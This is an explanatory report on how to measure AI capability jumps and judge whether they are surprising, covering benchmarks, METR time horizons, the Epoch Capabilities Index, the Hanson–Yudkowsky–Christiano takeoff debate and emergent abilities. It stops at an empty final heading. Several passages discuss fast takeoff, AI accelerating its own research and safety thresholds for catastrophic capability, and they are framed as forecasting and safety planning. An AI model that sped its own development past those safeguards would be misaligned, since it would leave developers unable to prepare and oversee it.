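# How often AI capabilities jump, and how to judge whether a jump is surprisingly big

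## What a capability jump is

A capability jump is a rise in the measured performance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that goes well beyond what earlier progress suggested. AI companies release new systems every few months, and most test results are fairly close to the earlier trend, but occasionally one is far above it. In February 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the model could complete programming tasks that take a human about 12 hours. That was double the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

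The result led many people to think AI progress was speeding up. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Judging a case like this requires a few terms, most of them from ordinary statistics.

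### Scores, records and trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A well-known one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Random guessing earns 25%. Lee reports that the best model scored 43.9% when the benchmark appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores cluster just below the ceiling, as they do here.

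A saturated benchmark cannot show a jump, however much better the new system is. A benchmark that is too hard can also fail to show one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and its much more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The record, or state of the art, is the best score published on a benchmark up to a given date. The frontier is the best performance at a given date, either among all systems or among one developer's systems. To trace the frontier over time, Ho and colleagues keep only the models that were the most capable yet when they were released. An analyst must also decide whether to count unreleased models, since companies run some internally that are stronger than any they sell.

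The reference trend is the line or curve that an analyst fits to earlier results and uses to judge a new one. The residual is the distance between the new result and the trend's value for that date. Anyone who calls a result a jump has a reference trend in mind, even if they never drew it, and two people with different trends will get different residuals from the same score.

### Two composite measures

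Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long-term trend, so much of the argument about jumps relies on two measures that cover a wider range.

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose models A and B have both taken one benchmark, and models B and C have both taken another. B's two results indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, and that lets the analyst compare A with C, though they share no test. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, with one formula:

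expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores climb as capability passes D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The fitting procedure searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores, without using information about release dates or computing power.

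A benchmark's slope strongly affects how big a jump looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same underlying improvement looks more than twice as big on ARC-AGI.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to those two. The scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere along it. Scores can shift slightly when new data arrives, even for old models, so a residual should use numbers from a single edition of the index. The index also reduces ability to one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark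 than its overall level predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Still, when they plotted the frontier against time, capability rose in roughly a straight line, even though the fitting procedure did not use dates. That makes the ECI a convenient basis for a reference trend. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

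The second measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

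A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the system usually finishes much faster. A system with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the horizons inferred from models' ECI scores, at 80% success, are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks.

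*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Analysts therefore usually plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, so the distance from 1 hour to 2 hours equals the distance from 8 hours to 16. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and halving the doubling time makes the line twice as steep. A doubling time of seven months means the horizon grows a bit more than threefold a year, while four months means eightfold growth.

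On such a scale, the residual is the ratio of the estimate to the prediction. For Claude Opus 4.6, starting from GPT-5.2's 6 hours and assuming a doubling every four months gives a prediction of about 8.5 hours two months later. The estimate of 12 hours is 1.4 times that, which is half a doubling, or two months of progress at the assumed rate. This is much less dramatic than "twice the previous record", and the predicted 8.5 hours is well inside METR's interval.

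The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and Epoch AI equates 5 ECI points with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, as of the index's launch. By November 2026, though, the time horizon was nearing the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. METR had warned since May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

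### One high score, three explanations

Suppose a benchmark's top new system scores 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four successive periods. Extending that trend of 2 points per period gives 18 for the fifth. If the actual score is 24, the residual is 6 points.

The residual is 6 points, or three periods' worth of progress at 2 points per period. On the old trend, the score would not have reached 24 until period eight. We can't tell what happened until we have scores from later periods.

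| Period | Reference trend | Outlier | Step | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 28 | 40 |

If the next scores are 20 and 22, the 24 was an outlier and the field is back on its old trend. If they are 26 and 28, the 24 was a step, a one-off rise in level after which progress continues at the old rate, and the residual stays at 6. If they are 32 and 40, the slope has changed, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, here from 2 points per period to 8. The residual then grows from 6 to 12 to 18.

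All three columns show 24 for period five. Retesting the system would help a little, because a lucky run usually doesn't repeat. But a score that holds up on retest could still be the start of a step or a slope change, or come from one unusually good system that nobody manages to follow up. Formal tests for steps and slope changes also need data from later periods.

A chart of record scores can hide a return to trend, because a record can't fall. If an outlier scores 24 in period five and the best new systems in the next two periods score 20 and 22, the record stays at 24, and the outlier looks like a breakthrough followed by stagnation. A chart of the best new system from each period would show the drop to 20 and the return to trend.

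Real series have uneven gaps between releases and noise in every score, but the ambiguity is the same. Accelerations may also be gradual, which Epoch AI mentions as a weakness of its detection method because the method looks for a single breakpoint. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal research. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had gained on the AECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone one could defend a different reading, in which scores jumped once, at the model called Mythos, and progress otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of later, unreleased models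 made that reading hard to sustain.

### Size and surprise

A residual measures the size of a jump, but not how surprising it is. Surprise is how improbable the result was under a forecast made before anyone knew it, so the forecast has to include a spread as well as a central guess.

Suppose two people both forecast a score of 18 for period five and the actual score is 24, so the residual is 6 for both. The first thought scores rarely stray from the trend and gave her forecast a standard deviation of 1 point. That made the probability of a score of 24 or more about one in a billion, so she should conclude that her picture of the field was wrong. The second had seen scores vary widely and used a standard deviation of 5, which gave 24 or more a probability of about 12%, so he has little to explain.

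A small residual can also be surprising. A third forecaster might know that the developer had spent ten times the usual amount on training, and expect a score of 30, give or take 2. A score of 20 would be only 2 points above the reference trend, but it would greatly surprise this forecaster because it is 10 points below their forecast.

People likewise came to METR's finding about Anthropic with different expectations. Mowshowitz wrote that he did not find a doubled rate of progress surprising because he had already shifted his expectations in that direction. By his account, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A long-running dispute between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky is also largely about what one should have expected beforehand.

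It is easier to judge whether a jump is surprising when the forecast was written down, because people who rely on memory tend to think they saw it coming. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published numerical predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

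### Why the difference matters

If capabilities grow smoothly, a dangerous one should appear first in a weaker form. Systems that are somewhat good at breaking into computer networks would come before systems that are very good at it, and developers and governments would have time to react. A large enough jump would leave them without that time.

Some safety plans only work if the company can see a capability threshold coming. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one at Anthropic. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it intends to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's best guess was that by October the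 company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI labs should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research.

Suppose that, in the invented series, a score of 30 is dangerous and safeguards take four periods to build. A developer who sees a score of 24 in period five has six periods left if the result was an outlier, and three if it was a step. If the slope has changed, the next system will already be dangerous. The safeguards will be ready in time only if the result was an outlier, and the developer has to decide whether to start building them before knowing which case it is.

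Extrapolation has done reasonably well so far, but it has tended to predict milestones too late. In March 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that two to four more years of the existing trend would produce systems able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. Twenty months later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a report that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. The comparison is loose, because METR's new task suite differs from the old one and is still weighted towards work that a computer can check. On its face, though, the milestone came before even the early end of the range. For anyone who scheduled safeguards by that forecast, an early arrival is more harmful than a late one, because the safeguards may not be ready.

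## Why researchers disagree about what is surprising

Forecasters expect different things from AI largely because they have different ideas of how technology improves. The argument goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on their shared blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 retelling, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention builds on earlier ones. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change. In late 2021, Paul Christiano argued the gradual side against him, and the two tried to work out what would surprise each of them.

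### Hanson: many small innovations

Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it across the whole world, not inside one system. One team could get far ahead of the rest only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, coming in a few large packages instead of many small ones. Research on innovation has generally found that most of the value comes from small improvements, and Hanson says that computer science and AI have so far followed the same pattern. He grants some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

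About ten years after the debate, Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This program, from Google's AI company DeepMind, used nothing people had learned about the board game Go, and it very quickly became stronger than earlier programs. Hanson replied that one big research result, like one huge earthquake, shouldn't much change our estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

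Yudkowsky had also asked what could change Hanson's mind before the world ended. Hanson proposed a citation test. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines have nearly the same distribution. Big advances attract more citations than small ones, so if progress in machine learning were lumpier than in other fields, its citations should be concentrated in fewer papers. Hanson expected the test to show nothing unusual, even for recent years, but he had no result to report.

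Hanson himself also noticed a weakness in the test. Suppose two fields each produce five advances, with sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one field and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 in the other. If researchers cite papers according to their rank within the field, both fields will have the same distribution of citations, and the test will miss the giant advance. Hanson thought this was unlikely and suggested patent values might be a more direct measure. His broader evidence about innovation is more persuasive. It supports a low base rate for big lumps, though it can't show whether AI is one of the exceptions.

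### Christiano: smooth where many people are trying

Christiano claims that when many people are working on something and making steady progress, giant jumps are surprising and account for little of the total progress. He also claims that many people will usually be working on something if it is worth a lot of money. Transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would be worth an enormous amount, so he expects fairly smooth progress towards it. He presents both claims as what typically happens and allows for exceptions.

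The exceptions should mostly be in neglected areas. Even there, Christiano says, a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention to the new technology until it overtakes the old one, but in a big field people start investing well before then. He gives solar power, digital computers and deep learning (the method behind today's language models) as examples. An observer of a big field can plot the progress of both technologies as smooth curves and see in advance roughly where they will cross.

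Christiano still put about 30% on a "fast takeoff", in which world economic output doubles in one year without first doubling over a four-year period, and 10 to 20% on the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky describes. He had meant the definition of a fast takeoff to describe something without historical precedent. When a commenter pointed to a dataset with two comparable accelerations (on a much slower timescale) around the agricultural revolution, Christiano accepted he was wrong about this, although he was sceptical of the ancient figures.

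### Yudkowsky: jumps are ordinary

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a central component that starts working once enough pieces are in place, and that its effects then accumulate quickly, as they did with humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the 2021 conversations. According to its index, he thinks nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities across the board), and it's hard to predict when or how someone will. He expects that AGI will probably take us by surprise when it arrives and soon be powerful enough to save or destroy the world. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an entry in a competition for summaries of AI safety arguments, calls Christiano's side gradualists and Yudkowsky's side catastrophists. The catastrophists expect something like a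 phase transition, as when water suddenly freezes.

Yudkowsky thinks a trend might continue or might break, and that he usually can't tell which beforehand. He thinks somebody can always produce a straight line leading up to a breakthrough after it happens, because by then they know which graph to draw. So a smooth curve doesn't impress him unless someone was using it to make predictions before the event.

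### What the two offered to predict in 2021

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up a result that he thought might flatly contradict Christiano's view. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million, 2,000 times as many. Yudkowsky said the comparison wasn't fair, because MuZero seemed to have reached a higher level of play, but he initially thought the real improvement was between tenfold and a hundredfold.

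The estimate shrank as people looked into it. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noted that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous record for the same number of frames. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of game scores means little, and that we should ask how many frames the older program would need to catch up. The writer Gwern estimated about four times as many. Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher, but he didn't find a fourfold gain astonishing, because he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of 4 and 2. Those guesses imply a trend of about 2.8 times per year, so a gain of 4 is 1.4 times the prediction, or half a doubling above it.

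MuZero was also the wrong baseline, because it had never held the record for learning from so few frames. That record belonged to SPR, a program from an academic group. EfficientZero essentially combined SPR's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching through possible moves. Christiano thought that academics would have expected this combination to work well, but that few had tried it because MuZero was hard to reimplement. DeepMind researchers had done much the same thing that year, in harder environments than Atari, and published their own paper at about the same time.

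Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked whether a fourfold gain counted against Christiano. Yudkowsky said it didn't, because a fourfold gain in two years was normal for software. Later that month, Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a point. Christiano agreed that it was a small one, since nobody had settled how big the gain was.

Christiano wanted to make predictions in advance instead. He offered to bet on language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robots, translation, or which company would achieve something first, and said he expected to do better than Yudkowsky in almost any category. Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event he had a strong opinion about, because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable.

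Yudkowsky and Christiano did discuss a few cases. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that machines would translate text in real time about as well as a fairly strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as they could. He thought speech translation would probably work too, with more delay and at a higher cost, but would not be built into ordinary video calls. He expected Google to be well ahead, using a big language model and familiar methods. He also gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024.

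Yudkowsky agreed that very good translation was within reach. But he guessed that most of the perhaps 300 programmers in the field were making tiny improvements to existing methods, and he thought people could miss a big opportunity indefinitely. Christiano asked why this kind of neglect should be about 50% likely for transformative AI but less than 10% likely for translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed, and they didn't settle the question. They later found that they disagreed more clearly about the odds of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

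Christiano also said he would be surprised by a big commercial application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area, and that this would count against his view. If EfficientZero's method had turned out to be crucial for making robots work, for example, he would have been much more surprised than he was by its Atari scores.

### Smooth ideas and smooth results

Researchers disagree partly about what should improve smoothly. One commenter distinguished qualitatively new ideas from incremental improvements. A new idea needs a lot of detailed work before it performs well, so the first version may beat the record by only a little. But it may allow faster progress afterwards, in which case progress would speed up without a jump in performance. Christiano said this was broadly compatible with his view, since he was predicting performance and didn't need each technology to develop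 from the last.

For example, Christiano said you could barely see the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky said the same was probably true of an earlier technique for training deep networks, but that it would be hard to reproduce modern results without the inventions of that period. He added that he didn't think he and Christiano disagreed about this.

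Researchers disagree more about what a small improvement could lead to. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which Google researchers publish a technique that looks like a 20% improvement but lets another system keep learning while it operates, which it couldn't do at all before. A benchmark for the original task would show only a small deviation from the trend, so nobody watching it would see the danger.

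OpenAI's GPT-3 language model led to a similar dispute. Researchers often measure language models by perplexity, how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A commenter plotted perplexity over time and found that GPT-3 had arrived one or two years early, which he considered a discontinuity but not a shocking one. Gwern replied that hardly anyone cares about perplexity itself. No one could have used the graph to predict when models would write useful code or learn a new task from a few examples. He thought the curve was smooth only because it averaged hundreds or thousands of abilities, each of which improved in sudden bursts.

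Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and compared the approach to using the growth of the human brain to predict the date of the Moon landing. Christiano said he was happy to predict practical things, such as how much people would pay for AI or which jobs it would do. The commenter mentioned a Google chatbot whose human ratings had improved in a nearly straight line as perplexity fell.

I think the claims about GPT-3 are compatible, because they concern different measures.

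People who tracked perplexity could fairly call GPT-3 slightly early, but those who followed what the model could do had good reason to be stunned. Gwern's objection is much weaker against a trend in performance on a useful task, because that trend measures what people care about.

### Where the field ends

Yudkowsky said he couldn't reconcile Christiano's model with the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small teams often beat big corporations. A commenter developed this into a general objection that the model can explain any jump afterwards if its defenders can choose how narrowly to define the field. If a startup succeeds where large companies failed, a defender can say that few people were working on that startup's problem, even though many were working on software. Similarly, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were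 working on flight if you include balloons and airships. And if a small group one day built transformative AI with some "Technology X", a defender could say that AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't.

One reply was that the model does predict jumpier progress in more narrowly defined fields, because the jumps in different parts of a broad field average out. The commenter liked this answer but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, might look like a small jump if you average over all military technology, even though that one part of the field had an outsized effect.

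Another person suggested looking at all startups, including the failures. If startups as a group earned 100% returns while the rest of the economy earned 5%, that would be evidence against Christiano's model, but a 10% return would look like an ordinary reward for risk. The commenter answered that this test only concerns the average, and that expected progress can be smooth even if actual progress is not.

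Christiano replied that he is surprised when an uncrowded technology rapidly overtakes the best existing one at a task people care about, even if the task is as broad as "make money". He said this happens but accounts for a minority of progress. His reply answers much of the objection because the field now includes everyone attempting the task, whatever method they use, so a defender can no longer narrow it to the users of Technology X.

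It leaves a problem with cause and effect, which the commenter also raised. People may crowd into a field because it offers plenty of small, profitable improvements, so the crowding may not be what makes progress smooth. In that case, the number of people in AI is evidence of what progress is like today, but weaker evidence about whether a big jump is still to come.

The chance of a jump depends on the period as well as the field. In a related discussion, one participant accepted a 24% chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches roughly human level below 5%. These figures are consistent because the second covers only a small part of that history. Anyone comparing a jump with a base rate should choose both the field and the period before looking at the result.

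### Whether anyone had been trying

EfficientZero was less surprising to Christiano because few people had been trying hard to build AI that could learn Atari games from so little play. If DeepMind had made a serious attempt in 2020 and failed, he said, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress. The same score would then have been stronger evidence against his view.

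Some measures rise abruptly because nobody was trying to raise them. One example from the discussions is petroleum use, which can shoot up when petroleum replaces another fuel. People want to heat their homes and travel, so a better test is whether heating and travel suddenly became much easier. The number of researchers who use neural networks is a flawed measure of AI progress for the same reason.

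Yudkowsky argued against Christiano that if a big jump is unsurprising in an area where nobody has tried hard for two years, the last advance before AGI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expected far more people to be working on anything close to transformative AI than were working on language models in 2021.

Human evolution was Yudkowsky's main example of a neglected corner. For most of their history, humans were slower than cheetahs, and an investor who cared only about speed would have put money into better muscles and tendons. Intelligence made humans the fastest animals only once they were smart enough to build vehicles, and by then they had already taken over. AGI might likewise look like a poor investment until very late.

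Christiano accepted that humans' complete victory over other species fits Yudkowsky's story better than his own. But he argued that evolution wasn't selecting animals for their ability to do science, and that it doesn't involve copying competitors' successes or raising money for promising projects. He also expected mediocre general AI to be extremely valuable for speeding up research, years before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to replace humans at designing better robots would already mean the end was close. This is probably their most important disagreement, since a long period of useful but mediocre AI would attract the investment that Christiano's argument needs.

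### Whether anyone had written it down

Yudkowsky and Christiano could both feel vindicated by the same events. Yudkowsky had complained about people who were surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him much. Yudkowsky answered that it's important to state such expectations in advance, ideally in public, and gave Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, some credit for foreseeing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano thought Yudkowsky should also state his expectations in advance.

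Forecasts from people who think jumps are common are hard to compare with forecasts from people who think they are rare, because most of the individual jumps being forecast won't happen. Christiano suggested grouping the forecasts. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five unrelated jumps a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none happens, that outcome was about 2.4 times as likely under Christiano's forecast as under Yudkowsky's (0.95⁵ against 0.8⁵). If exactly one happens, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. A single jump is therefore weak evidence, and so is a single year without one.

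Comparing two people's forecasts only works if both give numbers. Someone who says that a jump "wouldn't surprise me" can take credit if it happens without being marked wrong if it doesn't. Christiano complained about this asymmetry and said he should get some credit each time an exciting result turned out to be ordinary.

### Calendar time or inputs

Whether GPT-3 looks like a jump also depends on whether its performance is plotted against time or computing power. On the commenter's chart of perplexity against time, it was a year or two early. But OpenAI had used far more computing power on it than others were using on language models, and the result was ordinary for that amount. Christiano thought the interesting thing about GPT-3 was that performance kept improving with scale as it had before, when pessimists had expected the trend to break.

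Google DeepMind's safety planning relies on this distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. It does not assume that they improve smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems start doing AI research, progress could accelerate drastically and still fit the assumption, because research effort would be rising too.

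For example, suppose 100 researchers improve a system by 1 point per month. AI systems then begin to do the work of another 300 researchers, and the system improves by 4 points per month. Monthly progress has quadrupled, but each point still takes 100 researcher-months of work, so on DeepMind's assumption the progress is not discontinuous.

This makes the assumption hard to check from outside a company. If an analyst doesn't know how much research the AI systems are doing, any acceleration could be due to extra effort that nobody counted. For the same reason, METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been gaining at nearly twice the earlier rate can't settle the matter on its own. People also still have to build safeguards in calendar time. Shah and colleagues recognise this and propose having AI do more of the safety work as well.

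Researchers who monitor capability thresholds can tolerate some jumps, provided these are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and don't take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success all at once. They cite fairly good evidence that general capabilities are predictable. In one study, researchers predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. But another study's predictions of broad benchmark scores were off by up to 20 points when it extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, which is much less reassuring for anyone monitoring a threshold.

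### When jumps average out

Shah and colleagues also give a reason to expect continuity. AI research has billions of dollars a year and thousands of researchers, so the work divides into many subproblems. Some are complements, meaning the system needs all of them, and a breakthrough on one only moves the bottleneck to another. Others are substitutes, in which case overall progress is roughly the sum of many contributions. If those contributions are at least partly independent, a jump in one will make little difference to the total.

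Whether the subproblems are independent matters a great deal. Suppose overall progress is the average of progress on 25 subproblems, each of which typically improves by 10 points a year with a standard deviation of 10. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the average is only 2, and the probability of an overall gain of at least 20 points, double the usual amount, is about one in 3.5 million (assuming a normal distribution). If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 5.7 and the probability rises to 4%. Adding more correlated subproblems barely reduces the standard deviation, which is still about 5.5 with a thousand of them.

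A new training method could easily create that kind of correlation, because it can improve many abilities at once. DeepMind's researchers consider a discontinuous improvement from a new method unlikely but don't rule it out, and they say they would have to rethink their approach if a different paradigm replaced the current one. A better way of using existing models, such as a new prompting technique, could also improve many abilities at once. If outsiders discovered one that worked on publicly available models, many people could gain new capabilities almost immediately, with very little additional computing power and before anyone had tested those capabilities for safety.

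Averaging also fails if a few advances are vastly bigger than the rest, as the commenter said of the Manhattan Project. In the example above, a single gain of 500 points would raise the average by 20, or two years of normal progress, even if the other 24 results were ordinary.

Complements can produce jumps too. Suppose a system has three essential parts and performs only as well as the weakest. If the parts are at 90, 30 and 30, raising the second to 90 doesn't improve performance, but then raising the third to 90 triples it. A commenter on Hanson's blog gave the atomic bomb as an example, saying that many of the improvements that led to it added nothing to the largest possible explosion until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

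This resembles Yudkowsky's view of intelligence, in which the pieces do little until they come together. Shah and colleagues find such threshold arguments the most compelling against their view. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds, yet large discontinuities are rare, based on AI Impacts' survey of historical cases. So if AI is approaching its last bottleneck, the averaging argument gives little support for continuity, and the case depends mostly on that historical base rate.

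## Choosing a score on which to measure the jump

People disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump partly because they scored it differently. The choice of score can make steady progress look like a jump, or hide a real one, so an analyst should choose a score before asking how big the jump was.

### When every token has to be right

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a task has a 20-token answer and the examiner gives credit only if all 20 tokens are right. If a model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and an error on one token doesn't affect the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is p²⁰.

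| Per-token accuracy | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 10 points and then by 9, which looks like steady progress, but the share of fully correct answers rises by 11 points and then by 70. If the answers were 5 tokens long, the same three models would get 33%, 59% and 95% of them fully correct, so longer answers make the jump look sharper.

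Per-token accuracy may not give the truer picture. The error rate per token halves as accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 but falls tenfold as it rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so someone tracking error rates would see an acceleration too.

A small test exaggerates the jump further. If the test had only 50 questions, the weakest model would have a better than even chance of getting them all wrong, and researchers might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. On average, it would get 11 or 12 right on a test with 1,000 questions.

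A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If the benchmark records only whether the score is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question with two options, a model's mark goes from zero to full credit when its probability for the right answer goes from 49% to 51%. A benchmark with many questions will smooth this out, unless the model starts getting a lot of them right at about the same scale.

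### The first list of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google and elsewhere drew attention to tasks on which small models seemed to fail completely and large ones did well. They defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They compared models by scale, while this report mostly compares them by date, but the choice of score matters in the same way for both.

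"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected examples from published results and measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations to show the same rise. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

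A flat score can be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the problem. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a much larger model, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues wrote that requiring an exact match on a long answer might make gradual improvement look like emergence. For six of the tasks, they computed the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. The loss was already improving in small models whose ordinary scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on some classification tasks, which have no intermediate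 steps to reward.

Several of their examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its creators had proposed a measure, breakthroughness, of how abruptly performance rises with scale. It is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the typical change between models next to each other in size. The typical change is the square root of the median squared change. Breakthroughness is negative if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst.

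*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calculates breakthroughness for scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the typical change is 10, and the breakthroughness is 85 / 10 = 8.5. Three equal steps from 5% to 90% would give 3. Scores of 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90% would give 850, although the final jump is only about 15 points larger than in the survey's example. The formula is far more sensitive to how flat the early scores are than to the size of the jump, and early scores are often flat because the test is too hard for the smaller models.

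### The metric critique

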